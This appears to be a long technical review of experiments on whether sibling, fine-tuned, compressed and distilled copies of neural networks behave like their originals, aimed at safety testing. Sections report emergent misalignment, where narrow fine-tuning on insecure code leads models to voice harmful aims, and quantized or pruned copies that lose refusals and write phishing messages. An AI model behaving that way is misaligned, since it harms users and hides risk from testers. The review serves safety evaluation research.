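Juneja and colleagues computed the convexity gap for every pair of the 100 networks and used an algorithm to divide them into two clusters, one of 88 networks and one of 12. They did the same with 100 networks trained on Quora Question Pairs (QQP) to recognize duplicate questions. The unfamiliar inputs for that task came from PAWS-QQP, in which reordered words can change a question's meaning. The table gives the average scores. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and decreases with both missed duplicates and pairs wrongly labeled as duplicates.

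| Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (familiar), accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| HANS word overlap (unfamiliar), accuracy | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP (familiar), F1 | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| PAWS-QQP (unfamiliar), F1 | 0.436 | 0.424 |

On MNLI, the 12 networks in the smaller cluster largely ignore word order. Those in the larger cluster are more sensitive to sentence structure, but they have their own shortcut of assuming that a sentence implies any complete clause inside it. For example, they tend to accept that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" implies "The artist slept". However, a network's basin leaves much of its behavior unexplained. Within the larger cluster, HANS accuracy has a standard deviation of 11 points, and the average is still well below chance. On PAWS-QQP, the clusters differ by only 0.012.

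Like the convexity gap, plain weight distance divided the networks into clear clusters that predicted their scores on unfamiliar inputs. Barrier height gave weaker clusters. Weight symmetries apparently did not interfere, since a search for reordered nodes found none. Weight distance can therefore help predict behavior after a shift, but it did so here because there were 100 siblings to compare. A single distance between one original and one surrogate would not show whether the two were in the same cluster.

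Second, the clusters also differed on familiar inputs. On MNLI, the gap of half a percentage point is 2.5 times the standard deviation within the larger cluster. On QQP, the clusters were 7 standard deviations apart on familiar inputs but only 2.4 apart on unfamiliar ones. Familiar performance therefore did help distinguish the clusters, although Juneja and colleagues caution that they measured it on the same data as the convexity gap. A tester would struggle to use this difference, because half a point is about 49 of the 9,815 MNLI test examples, and nothing in those 49 errors indicates that a network ignores word order.

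### How far the pattern extends

The match between basins and behavior is less clear in other cases. Juneja and colleagues trained 48 networks to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and only one lay outside the main basin. It did better than the others on sentences from unfamiliar sources, but one network is weak evidence. They also tested RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but more pre-training. The barriers were about as high as before, but the networks did not form clear clusters. When they trained BERT's final layer first and the rest afterward, the clusters mostly disappeared, while the distribution of HANS scores changed only slightly.

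*Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which calls for more research on how training produces behavior, cites this work as evidence that clusters of behavior correspond to different basins. That is a fair description of the BERT results on MNLI, but not of the RoBERTa results.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) reanalyzed 20 of McCoy and colleagues' networks, the ten best and ten worst on the word-overlap pairs. Brown and colleagues attached the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and tested the combination on MNLI. Accuracy hardly fell when both networks came from the same group. It fell more when a good network was combined with a bad one, but only if the join was in roughly the last quarter of the layers. The difference between the groups could therefore be measured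 using only familiar inputs. But Brown and colleagues had already used HANS scores to form the groups, and they did not try to sort unlabeled networks this way.

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, connect barriers to interventional agreement. They call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both networks' loss unchanged. In one experiment, they added a small box to photographs. The box's position gave away the correct label, so a network could rely on either the box or the object in the picture. They conjecture that if a barrier separates two well-trained networks even after allowing for symmetries, the networks rely on different features. They support this by analyzing a simplified case and experimenting on several sets of images.

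The experiments also show that a test on clean data can mislead. Lubana and colleagues trained a network on photographs of which 60% contained the box, then fine-tuned it on 2,500 photographs without one. It scored 75.7% on test photographs with no box. When they put the box in random positions, accuracy fell to 23.6%. When they kept the box in place but replaced the photograph with one of another object, the network still gave the answer the box indicated 83.4% of the time. The network still relied on the box after fine-tuning, but only the tests that altered the images revealed this.

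A safety tester would want the converse of the conjecture to hold, so that two networks with no barrier between them rely on the same features. Lubana and colleagues do not claim this, and it fails in a purely linear model, where a straight low-loss line connects any two solutions even if they use different features.

Curved paths are even less informative. Given enough spare capacity, low-loss curves exist between networks that rely on completely different features. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) also reports such curves between separately trained image generators and between models that match pictures with captions. Juneja and colleagues followed such a curve from a BERT network that uses the word-overlap shortcut to another that mostly does not. The loss on MNLI stayed nearly constant along the curve, but the loss on HANS rose and fell.

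### Predicting the rule from attention patterns

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. They designed the task so that two rules fit the training strings perfectly. The first rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The second also requires the parentheses to nest properly, so that closing parentheses never outnumber opening ones when the string is read from left to right. Every training string satisfies both rules, like `(())`, or neither, like `(()))`. The unseen strings, such as `))((`, satisfy only the first rule.

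All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On unfamiliar strings, 66 networks accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them, as the nesting rule requires. Another 18 accepted a string only if it began with an opening parenthesis. They cannot have relied on this third rule for familiar strings, because it gives the wrong answer for half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the networks learned to override it only on familiar inputs. It is a small example of hidden behavior, since it can't be detected from the networks' answers on familiar strings.

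Li and colleagues then tried to predict the rule from attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that determine which symbols it draws on at each step. On familiar strings, they could see that a head in some networks separated the positions where more parentheses had closed than opened from all the others. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the unfamiliar strings. But only 68% of the networks that rejected most of those strings had such a head.

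The 270 networks also differed in depth and other training settings, so Li and colleagues checked whether the settings alone could predict which networks follow the nesting rule. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen network that follows the rule ranks above one that does not, so 0.5 is chance. For new networks with settings already seen, predictions from the heads scored 0.85 and predictions from the settings scored 0.95. For settings not seen before, the scores were 0.73 for the heads and only 0.54 for the settings.

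A second experiment comes closer to varying only the random seed. Li and colleagues examined 79 networks that turn English statements into questions. The training examples fit either rule, moving the first auxiliary verb or moving the main one. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", only moving the main auxiliary, "does", gives a correct question. An attention head that focused on the main auxiliary in familiar sentences predicted which auxiliary a network would move in unfamiliar ones, with a score of 0.76.

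The predictive heads do not necessarily produce the behavior. When Li and colleagues made all attention in the parenthesis networks uniform, a form of ablation, networks with one type of predictive head followed the nesting rule less, but those with another type followed it more. In the question networks, making the predictive heads' attention uniform changed almost nothing. A pattern can therefore indicate that a network follows a rule without causing it to do so. But Li and colleagues could establish what the patterns indicated only because they had many networks whose behavior on unfamiliar inputs they already knew, and a developer with one large model has no such collection.

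### Siblings and surrogates

Differences between siblings do not measure how faithful a compressed copy or a distilled student would be, because nobody compressed one sibling into another or trained one to reproduce another's answers. A compressed copy might keep the original's particular shortcut because it inherits the weights, while a smaller student might be unable to learn the original's rule. In the parenthesis experiment, none of the 90 one-layer networks learned the nesting rule, while only about 2% of the two-layer networks leaned toward the counting rule. But Li and colleagues did not train the small networks to imitate the larger ones, which might have changed the result.

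The unfamiliar inputs from HANS were also unusually revealing, because researchers already suspected that networks would use word overlap and could write sentences to expose it.

Agreement between sibling networks provides a baseline for judging a real surrogate. If a compressed version of one of McCoy and colleagues' networks agreed with its original on 93% of MNLI examples, that would be no better than the average agreement between siblings, so it would be no evidence that the copy had kept whatever distinguishes the original from the other 99.

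## Experiments on fine-tuned and compressed copies

A fine-tuned or compressed copy starts from the original's weights, so the distance between their weights is always defined. Researchers can measure how much the weights changed and how much the outputs changed on the inputs used to build the copy, then check which measurement better predicts what the copy does on other inputs.

### Weight change and output change

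Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, followed one image classifier through its training and compared its weight distance with its output distance,

‖f − g‖ = √E[|f(x) − g(x)|²]

One study compared changes in a network's weights with changes in its outputs at three scales: from one update to the next, from one epoch (a pass through the training data) to the next, and from the start of training to the current state. Networks whose weights had moved further from the start also had outputs that had changed more, although the relationship shifted as training went on. Between successive updates, the two distances were correlated late in training but less so early, when learning was fastest. Between successive epochs, they were negatively correlated for most of training. A few hundred images were enough to estimate the output distance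 to within a few percent, so a tester who can run both networks has little reason to rely on weights.

A later experiment held weight distance fixed. In *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025) took CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and moved its weights by 2% of their norm in random directions. They computed these directions from the weights, the internal features, the raw output scores, or a function distance that they define on artificially altered images. Only the changes based on function distance consistently preserved CLIP's accuracy on unfamiliar images. All the altered models were equally far from the original in weight distance, so weight distance could not have been used to distinguish them.

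### Predicting what a fine-tuned copy forgets

A network that learns a new task often gets worse at older ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This forgetting appears on inputs that are not in the fine-tuning data, so predicting it from that data alone resembles judging a surrogate before the inputs shift. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared many possible predictors of forgetting.

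The experiments required a task that a network can solve perfectly in many ways. In ParityMNIST, the network sees a handwritten digit and may answer with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for an image of a 4. Suppose the original network gives each even digit a probability of 18% and each odd digit 2% for this image. One fine-tuned copy gives each even digit 19.8% and each odd digit 0.2%. Another gives 95% to the digit 0, 1% to each of the other even digits and 0.2% to each odd digit. Both copies are right 99% of the time, but the KL divergence from the original is 0.14 for the first and 2.01 for the second.

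Shenfeld and colleagues first trained a small three-layer network on 500 digit images and 500 images from FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, with an extra input that indicated the task. Then they fine-tuned it on digits only and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. They used five training methods:

- reinforcement learning, which rewarded any answer of the correct parity
- the same with a penalty for moving away from the original's outputs
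- supervised training that labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1
- supervised training that labeled even digits 0 or 4 and odd digits 1 or 5 at random
- supervised training on "oracle" labels, drawn from the distribution closest to the original's in KL divergence among those that are always correct

They also varied the learning rates and schedules and counted networks saved partway through training, which gave about 500 runs per method. For each predictor, they fitted a quadratic curve and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains. Forward KL is KL(p‖q), where p is the original model's probabilities, and reverse KL is KL(q‖p).

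| Change between the original and the copy | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL divergence on the digits | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL divergence on the digits | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance on the digits | 0.80 |
| Squared-difference distance between outputs on the digits | 0.56 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weights, squared changes weighted by importance | 0.58 |
| Weights, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |
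| Internal activations, sum of absolute changes | 0.52 |
| Internal activations, squared-difference distance | 0.55 |

Forward KL predicted forgetting far better than any measure of weight change, even though the importance-weighted measure had the advantage of using inputs from the old task to estimate how much each weight matters there. Comparing outputs does not guarantee good predictions, since the squared-difference distance also uses outputs on the digits but predicted forgetting only about as well as the two better weight measures.

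The bounds on how disagreement grows under a shift cannot explain why KL divergence worked so well, because clothing images never occur in the digit data and so no finite M exists. The relationship must come from how training spreads a change from one kind of input to another, and it could fail for a copy produced in some other way.

Two further experiments suggest that the size of the change in outputs affects forgetting more than the training method does. Supervised training usually caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, but it caused less when it used the oracle labels. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a second network on the outputs of one that had learned by reinforcement, the second network matched the first's trade-off between learning and forgetting.

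They also fine-tuned the language model Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Forward KL on the new task again predicted forgetting, with an R² of 0.71. The table's comparison with weight measures comes only from the small image network.

The number format used in training can easily make weight measurements misleading. Earlier work had found that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of a model's weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to a 16-bit number format that rounds away very small updates. With 32-bit numbers, the same training changed almost every weight, but the resulting models performed identically.

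### How well the prediction holds up

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea on Llama and Qwen models. Across models, training methods and tasks, it found a Pearson correlation of 0.52 between forward KL and the average loss of accuracy on other tasks.

The correlation of 0.52 can't be compared directly with Shenfeld and colleagues' R² of 0.71. Pearson's r measures how closely points follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. For a straight-line fit, R² equals r², so a correlation of 0.52 means that KL divergence explains 27% of the variation. An R² of 0.71 from a straight line would correspond to a correlation of 0.84. Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a quadratic, which always explains at least as much variation as a line fitted to the same data, so the choice of curve may account for some of the gap.

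Part of it may also come from pooling different tasks. In Chen and colleagues' results for two small models, supervised training gave KL divergences between about 800 and 1,250 on an arithmetic puzzle, but between 3 and 48 on general-knowledge questions. The resulting losses of accuracy on other tasks overlapped, so a single KL threshold could not work for both the puzzle and the questions.

In all six combinations of model and task, reinforcement learning had the lowest KL divergence and caused the least forgetting. But KL did not reliably rank the other methods within a task. Chen and colleagues also tried supervised training on the model's own correct answers and on a larger model's. Of these two supervised copies, the one with the higher KL forgot less in four of the six combinations, though sometimes only slightly.

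Other tests also gave conflicting results. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between KL and forgetting on one dataset but often a negative one on another, with each correlation calculated from only six trained models. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that higher KL went with worse performance on an old task when models learned by evolutionary search, which tries out random changes to the weights, but found no such association when they learned by reinforcement.

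KL divergence on the fine-tuning data is therefore a useful warning sign of forgetting, and in the one direct comparison it was a much better one than weight distance. But forgetting is an average loss of known skills, so a changed response to a rare trigger would barely affect it.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also add behavior that nobody intended. Betley and others discovered emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned on examples that are harmful in one narrow way gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned models on ordinary programming requests answered with insecure code. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of open-ended questions unrelated to code, and some of these answers expressed misogyny or a wish to destroy humanity. The rate of misaligned answers was 4.7% for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

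A small or simple change to the weights can be enough. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning, leaves a weight matrix W as it is and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

W′ = W + BA

If B has r columns and A has r rows, the update has rank at most r. For a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix, a rank-1 update depends on only 10,000 numbers, although it can alter all 25 million weights. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports broad misalignment from a single rank-1 adapter, and also in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. A low-rank update can still move the weights a long distance, since multiplying B by 100 makes the update 100 times as large without changing its rank.

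The size of the change does not reliably predict this effect. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-32B on the same 6,000 examples of insecure code, some with rank-32 LoRA and some by updating all the weights. They asked each copy eight questions unrelated to code many times and had another AI model judge the answers. Over four training runs, the LoRA copies of the instruction-tuned model gave coherent but misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, and the fully fine-tuned copies 0.3%. A tester who collected 100 answers would have about a 97% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer from an average LoRA copy, and about a 29% chance from an average fully fine-tuned one.

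Within LoRA, the misalignment rate fell as the rank rose:

| Rank of the update | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% |
| 32 | 5.1% |
| 64 | 1.3% |

Full fine-tuning also moved the model's internal activations about 1.75 times as far as rank-1 LoRA did, yet the fully fine-tuned copy behaved better. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a highly restricted update cannot easily build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code and instead strengthens a general "misaligned persona" that the model already has. They note that higher-rank copies also learned the training examples more thoroughly, so rank may not be the only cause. The pattern did not appear in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions.

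They tested the effect of the size of the weight change more directly by repeating full fine-tuning with a penalty on the squared weight distance. At four penalty strengths, from none to strong, the rates of misaligned answers were 0.12%, 0.75%, 0.62% and 1.12%. The strongest penalty eliminated the insecure code the training was meant to teach, yet broad misalignment never rose far above its starting level. They ran each strength only once, and because the unpenalized copy was hardly misaligned, the experiment does not show whether a smaller change would preserve misalignment where it already exists.

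The training data can matter more than the fine-tuning method. When the examples contained bad medical advice instead of insecure code, LoRA and full fine-tuning of the instruction-tuned model produced misaligned answers at similar rates, 25% and 22%. Results can also vary by chance. In one of five LoRA runs on insecure code, the misalignment nearly disappeared, so that model would have been a misleading surrogate for the other four even though all five were trained on the same data.

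The direction of the change in weights may be more informative than its size. In Drake and Eberstadt's LoRA copies, the change lined up with the model's misalignment direction 3.7 times as strongly as expected by chance, compared with 1.4 times after full fine-tuning. But they had derived that direction from the misaligned answers of LoRA copies. With an independently derived direction, all the values were between 1.0 and 1.5, so a tester could not have used that direction to identify the misaligned copies. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* found that training on different harmful datasets changes the weights in similar directions. That might help a tester recognize a new case, provided the tester already has some misaligned copies for comparison.

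*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* offers a reason why narrow training has broad effects. The broadly misaligned solution fits the harmful examples better than the narrow one, even for a weight change of the same size. A KL penalty during training can keep the harmful behavior narrow, but the model returns to the broad solution when training continues without the penalty.

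Emergent misalignment also depends on incidental features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misaligned models seemed to recover almost immediately when trained on a few well-behaved examples, mostly because the training answers differed in length. When the lengths were equal, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. A developer who tests only the base model, or only the narrow skill that fine-tuning taught, would miss this.

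### Three ways to compress a network

Unlike fine-tuning, which is meant to teach a model something, compression is meant to save memory or computing time while changing the model's behavior as little as possible.

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so if these run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.237 becomes 0.2. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory for the weights to about a quarter.

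Pruning sets some weights to zero. The simplest version, magnitude pruning, removes those closest to zero. Pruning saves memory only if the software can store or skip the zeros efficiently.

Low-rank truncation works on whole matrices. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where each pattern uᵢvᵢᵀ has rank 1 and the singular value σᵢ gives its strength. Truncation keeps the k strongest patterns and discards the rest. For a matrix with n rows and n columns, this requires about 2nk numbers instead of n², so it saves memory when k is less than half of n.

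A small matrix shows how the errors differ:

| Matrix | Copy | Error |
|---|---|---|
| [3, 1; 1, 3] | truncated to rank 1: [2, 2; 2, 2] | [1, −1; −1, 1] |
| [3, 1; 1, 3] | pruned: [3, 0; 0, 3] | [0, 1; 1, 0] |

The squared error is 4 for truncation and 2 for pruning, out of a total of 20 for the original matrix, so the relative weight distances are 45% and 32%. Weight distance measures only the size of an error, but these two errors also affect inputs differently. The truncation error consists of a single pattern, so it doubles the length of some inputs and turns others into zero. The pruning error keeps the length of every input the same.

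### Similar accuracy, different answers

A compressed copy can score almost as well as its original while answering many questions differently. According to *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026), Dutta and others found that quantization changed 5% to 13.6% of answers from right to wrong or wrong to right, even when accuracy fell by less than 2%. Suppose the original answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. If the copy gets 50 of these wrong but 40 of the others right, accuracy falls only from 70% to 69%, although 90 answers have flipped.

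The same review reports that Hua and others compared 50 quantized models on 13 tests of social bias. As many as 21% of responses changed from biased to unbiased or the reverse. Responses a model was uncertain about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. This fits the idea that a small disturbance changes an answer only when two options are nearly tied. If so, compression should change confident refusals less often than hesitant ones, and a tester could check the margin between refusing and complying as well as the answer.

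Measuring on-distribution agreement by comparing the models' answers one by one reveals changed answers that don't show up in accuracy, but it misses changes on inputs left out of the comparison, such as harmful requests.

### Refusals lost in compression

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, asked whether a quantized copy that still writes well also still refuses harmful requests. The study covered 51 builds, including the baselines, of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Kadadekar measured text quality with three automatic scores and used separate tests for refusals, truthfulness, bias and resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards.

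In nine builds, quality improved or fell by no more than 2 percentage points, while the refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. A tenth build narrowly missed that quality limit, and its refusal rate fell by 11 points. The largest drop in refusals, 68 points, was in a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 1B that scored 8.5 points higher on one quality measure.

Because refusals fell by 68 percentage points, the uncompressed model must have refused at least 68% of the requests and complied with at most 32%. Testing it would therefore reveal at most about 32% of the requests that the compressed model complies with. Testing the compressed model to predict the uncompressed one would produce false alarms, because the compressed model complies with at least 68% of the requests that the uncompressed one refuses.

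The number of bits does not explain the loss of refusals. In GGUF, a common family of formats, the refusal rate of 4-bit copies changed by less than 3 points, according to an AI judge. With two other 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, the largest changes were 57 and 51 points. Seven of the 11 builds made with those two methods lost a large share of their refusals while their quality stayed stable or improved.

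Measurements inside the networks did not identify the dangerous builds either. Kadadekar measured the direction in each model's internal activity associated with refusal, both before and after compression. The cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 when they are identical, stayed above 0.97 in every quantized model tested, including those that had stopped refusing. Neurons associated with safety had 1.39 times as much quantization error as others, but this was also true of harmless builds.

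A check based on outputs worked better. Dangerous builds tended to lose their standard opening phrases for refusals and to produce longer, more varied ones. A score based on four such features flagged all ten dangerous builds and left 23 of the 45 compressed copies in a low-risk group. But Kadadekar chose the features and thresholds using the same copies, and the score requires running each copy on harmful requests. The score helps decide which builds need closer testing, but it cannot replace that testing.

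Pruning can weaken refusals too. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) found that removing 10% or 20% of the weights destabilized safety behavior, more in some models than in others. In one example it gives, a model refused to write a phishing message at 16-bit precision but wrote one after 4-bit quantization. This may happen because refusal relies on few parts of the network. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, cite work in which removing a few neurons substantially weakened a model's safety training.

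Compression can also make a model safer. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) selects weights to remove for this purpose. A copy pruned this way would be a bad surrogate for its original, because it could pass a test that the original fails. Quantization, however, can restore knowledge that developers tried to remove. Kadadekar cites work by Egashira and others in which quantization activated harmful behavior that the full-precision model suppressed.

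### Copies that invent steps

Testers know to check whether a model has stopped refusing requests it should refuse. Kennedy and Kennedy (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Safety*, looked for a less obvious failure in compressed models that have to follow a written procedure. They compared low-rank truncation with magnitude pruning in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

Developers often accept a compressed model if its perplexity stays close to the original's. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and its ratio between two models is

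perplexity ratio = exp( E[log p(x) − log q(x)] )

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the original and the copy give to each successive piece of text. The expression inside the exponential resembles a KL divergence, but it averages over text that people wrote, whereas KL divergence averages over the original's own predictions. Kennedy and Kennedy describe a ratio of up to 1.15 as the usual limit. Developers may also compare scores on a knowledge test, or compare the two networks' internal responses to random inputs.

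For their own test, Kennedy and Kennedy wrote artificial procedures, each with ten ordered steps and an eleventh that depended on a condition, such as whether the system was in maintenance mode. Each prompt contained the correct procedure and an irrelevant one, and the model had to list the exact steps to follow. They counted every step in the answer that belonged to the wider collection of procedures but not to the correct one, whether it was copied from the irrelevant procedure or appeared nowhere in the prompt.

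The tests on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B used 24 procedures, two versions of the condition and three random seeds, for a total of 144 paired comparisons for each copy. The Qwen3-8B test was smaller. The last column gives the relative weight distance over the compressed matrices, calculated from the squared errors that Kennedy and Kennedy report for two of the models.

| Copy | Perplexity ratio | Extra invented steps per query | Weight distance |
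|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, light truncation | 1.069 | 1.729 | 12.6% |
| Mistral, heavy truncation | 1.201 | 2.931 | 17.6% |
| Mistral, pruned | 1.176 | −0.146 | 17.9% |
| Llama, light truncation | 1.089 | 0.056 | 8.1% |
| Llama, heavy truncation | 1.290 | 1.285 | 11.0% |
| Llama, pruned | 1.289 | 0.069 | 8.5% |
| Qwen, truncated | 1.17 | 0.208 | |
| Qwen, pruned | 1.17 | 0.000 | |

The lightly truncated Mistral copy was well within the perplexity limit but invented 1.729 more steps per query than the original (95% confidence interval 1.076 to 2.424). The pruned Mistral copy invented no more steps than the original. Kennedy and Kennedy describe the two copies as matched in perplexity, but their table gives ratios of 1.069 for the lightly truncated copy and 1.176 for the pruned one, which is closer in perplexity to the heavily truncated copy. This strengthens the contrast, since the copy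 that predicted text less well followed the procedures better.

The evidence that copies can pass the perplexity check but fail the procedure test comes mainly from Mistral. The truncated Qwen copy has a ratio of 1.17, which is above the stated limit of 1.15, although the paper's table marks it as within the limit. On Llama, the copy within the limit showed no clear increase in invented steps, and the copy that invented many steps would have failed the perplexity check.

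Another truncated Qwen copy came closer to the original's outputs than a copy whose compression was distributed at random, but it invented 0.643 more steps per query than the original. Choosing the copy with the better fidelity score would not have avoided the invented steps.

### Judging the shape of a weight error

Kennedy and Kennedy then tried to predict these failures from the weights alone. For each compressed matrix t, they took the error ΔWₜ, the difference between the original weights and the copy's. They combined two quantities:

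error rate = Σₜ ‖ΔWₜ‖² / Σₜ ‖Wₜ‖²

coherent fraction = Σₜ (σ₁² + … + σ₈²) / Σₜ ‖ΔWₜ‖²

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries, and σ₁ to σ₈ are the eight largest singular values of the error ΔWₜ. The error rate is the square of the relative weight distance. The coherent fraction is the share of the squared error in the error's eight strongest patterns, so it measures the error's shape. If we counted only the strongest pattern in the small matrix example, the coherent fraction would be 100% for truncation and 50% for pruning.

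The screen flags a copy if its error rate is above 0.01 and its coherent fraction is above 0.007. It classified all six Mistral and Llama copies correctly. Using the error rate alone would have wrongly flagged the pruned Mistral copy, whose error rate of 0.0319 was about twice that of the lightly truncated copy that failed. Using the coherent fraction alone would have wrongly flagged the lightly truncated Llama copy, whose error was coherent but too small to matter.

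This is a more promising use of weights than distance alone, and it needs no test inputs, but the evidence is thin. Kennedy and Kennedy set the thresholds using the same six copies, and weight distance alone would get five of them right. The case for adding shape depends on the single pruned Mistral copy. The coherent fraction was also below 1% in every copy, from 0.0054 to 0.0060 after pruning and from 0.0079 to 0.0090 after truncation. Among these six, it only identifies the compression method, so some other difference between pruning and truncation could be the real cause.

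They also calculated both quantities for 18 further settings per model but did not run the procedure test on those copies. The screen flagged one heavily pruned Llama copy, which has yet to be tested for invented steps. The scheme does not fully account for quantization either. A heavily quantized copy failed the procedure test, but a moderately quantized one passed despite having a worse perplexity than a truncated copy that failed.

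Inventing a step is a mistake and shows no sign of malicious intent, but an agent that carries out a step from the wrong procedure could still do damage. These experiments don't show whether the same screen would detect lost refusals or a response to a hidden trigger. Finding out would require applying the screen to copies in which those behaviors are already known.

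## Experiments on distilled students

A distilled student doesn't need to share any of its teacher's weights, or even its architecture. Training only pushes the student's outputs toward the teacher's on a chosen set of inputs. Researchers can therefore use distillation to study agreement on inputs like those used in training separately from closeness of weights, and to test how far that agreement extends to other inputs.

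### How distillation works

The teacher processes an input and gives each possible answer a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The temperature T controls how evenly the softmax function spreads probability across the answers. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 become 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6% at T = 1, but 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6% at T = 4. A higher temperature gives the student more information about how the teacher ranks its less likely answers.

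The student then processes the same input and produces its own probabilities q. Its loss is

L = (1 − α) · H(y, q) + α · KL(p‖q)

where H(y, q) is small when the student gives a high probability to the correct answer y. The number α sets how much the teacher counts compared with the correct answers. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average loss over the distillation set, the inputs chosen for this purpose. With α = 1, the student never sees the correct answers and learns only from the teacher.

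In self-distillation, the student has the same architecture as the teacher, so it could copy the teacher perfectly by ending up with the same weights.

### Students that could match their teachers but did not

Stanton and colleagues used α = 1 in their main experiments. In an easy case, they trained a small teacher network on 200 images of handwritten digits, then trained a student with the same architecture on the teacher's outputs for up to about 758,000 images of handwritten characters. With enough images, the student gave the same answer as the teacher on over 99% of test digits.

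Students had more trouble matching their teachers on photographs. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, a student with the same 56-layer architecture as its teacher agreed with it on less than 80% of test images, a shortfall that limited capacity cannot explain. When the teacher was a group of five such networks with averaged probabilities, the best student reached 86%. Students of an unrelated teacher often came close to the same figure, so a large part of the agreement came from both models being right. The team found similar results with another architecture, a larger image collection and movie reviews.

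One possible explanation is too little data. Many different students may fit the teacher's answers on the distillation set but disagree elsewhere. Stanton and colleagues therefore varied the images, but the best variation raised agreement only from 84.5% to 86%. Adding noise or unrelated pictures lowered agreement. They also trained teachers on half of the photographs and students on either the other half or both halves. The new photographs raised agreement slightly, but never much above 85%.

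The other explanation is that training fails to find a good solution. The students did not fully match their teachers even on the distillation set. Agreement there was 95% when the set included 50,000 synthetic images, but only 60% when the team combined rotations, flips and color changes. Training a 20-layer network for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 raised this agreement only from 79% to 83%.

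To confirm that students could reach a better solution, Stanton and colleagues started them at a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up 25% of the mixture or less, the student settled in a different basin and disagreed with the teacher on many images. At 37.5%, it reached the teacher's basin and agreed on nearly 100%. Starting from the weights the teacher had before training did not improve agreement, which was 77.1% on test images compared with 77.2% from a random start. Having weights close to the teacher's can therefore make a student agree with it when training to match its outputs alone does not. But the method works only if the student is as large as the teacher, which removes the main reason for using a student.

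*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) likewise found that agreement in self-distillation always fell short of 100%, for training sets of various sizes.

### How much comes from the teacher

In *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained more than 3,900 networks on images, sounds and text to measure how much the teacher itself adds to the agreement between teacher and student. One group of control networks learned from the correct answers without a teacher. In self-distillation, these controls started from the same weights as the teacher but saw the examples in a different order. Another group used the distillation loss with random numbers in place of the teacher's outputs.

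The table shows how often each kind of network's top answer differed from the teacher's on test data. Each row covers one teacher and averages over ten students. The distilled students have α = 0.9, and the random controls have whichever α gave the lowest disagreement.

| Task and student | No teacher | Random targets | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, identical network | 4.5% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
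| TinyImageNet photographs, identical network | 15.3% | 19.0% | 15.1% |
| The same, teacher trained on altered images | 19.6% | 19.5% | 13.6% |
| ImageNet photographs, smaller network | 26.4% | 25.9% | 23.5% |
| Shakespeare text, identical network | 24.6% | 24.2% | 18.2% |
| Shakespeare text, smaller network | 25.2% | 25.2% | 21.4% |

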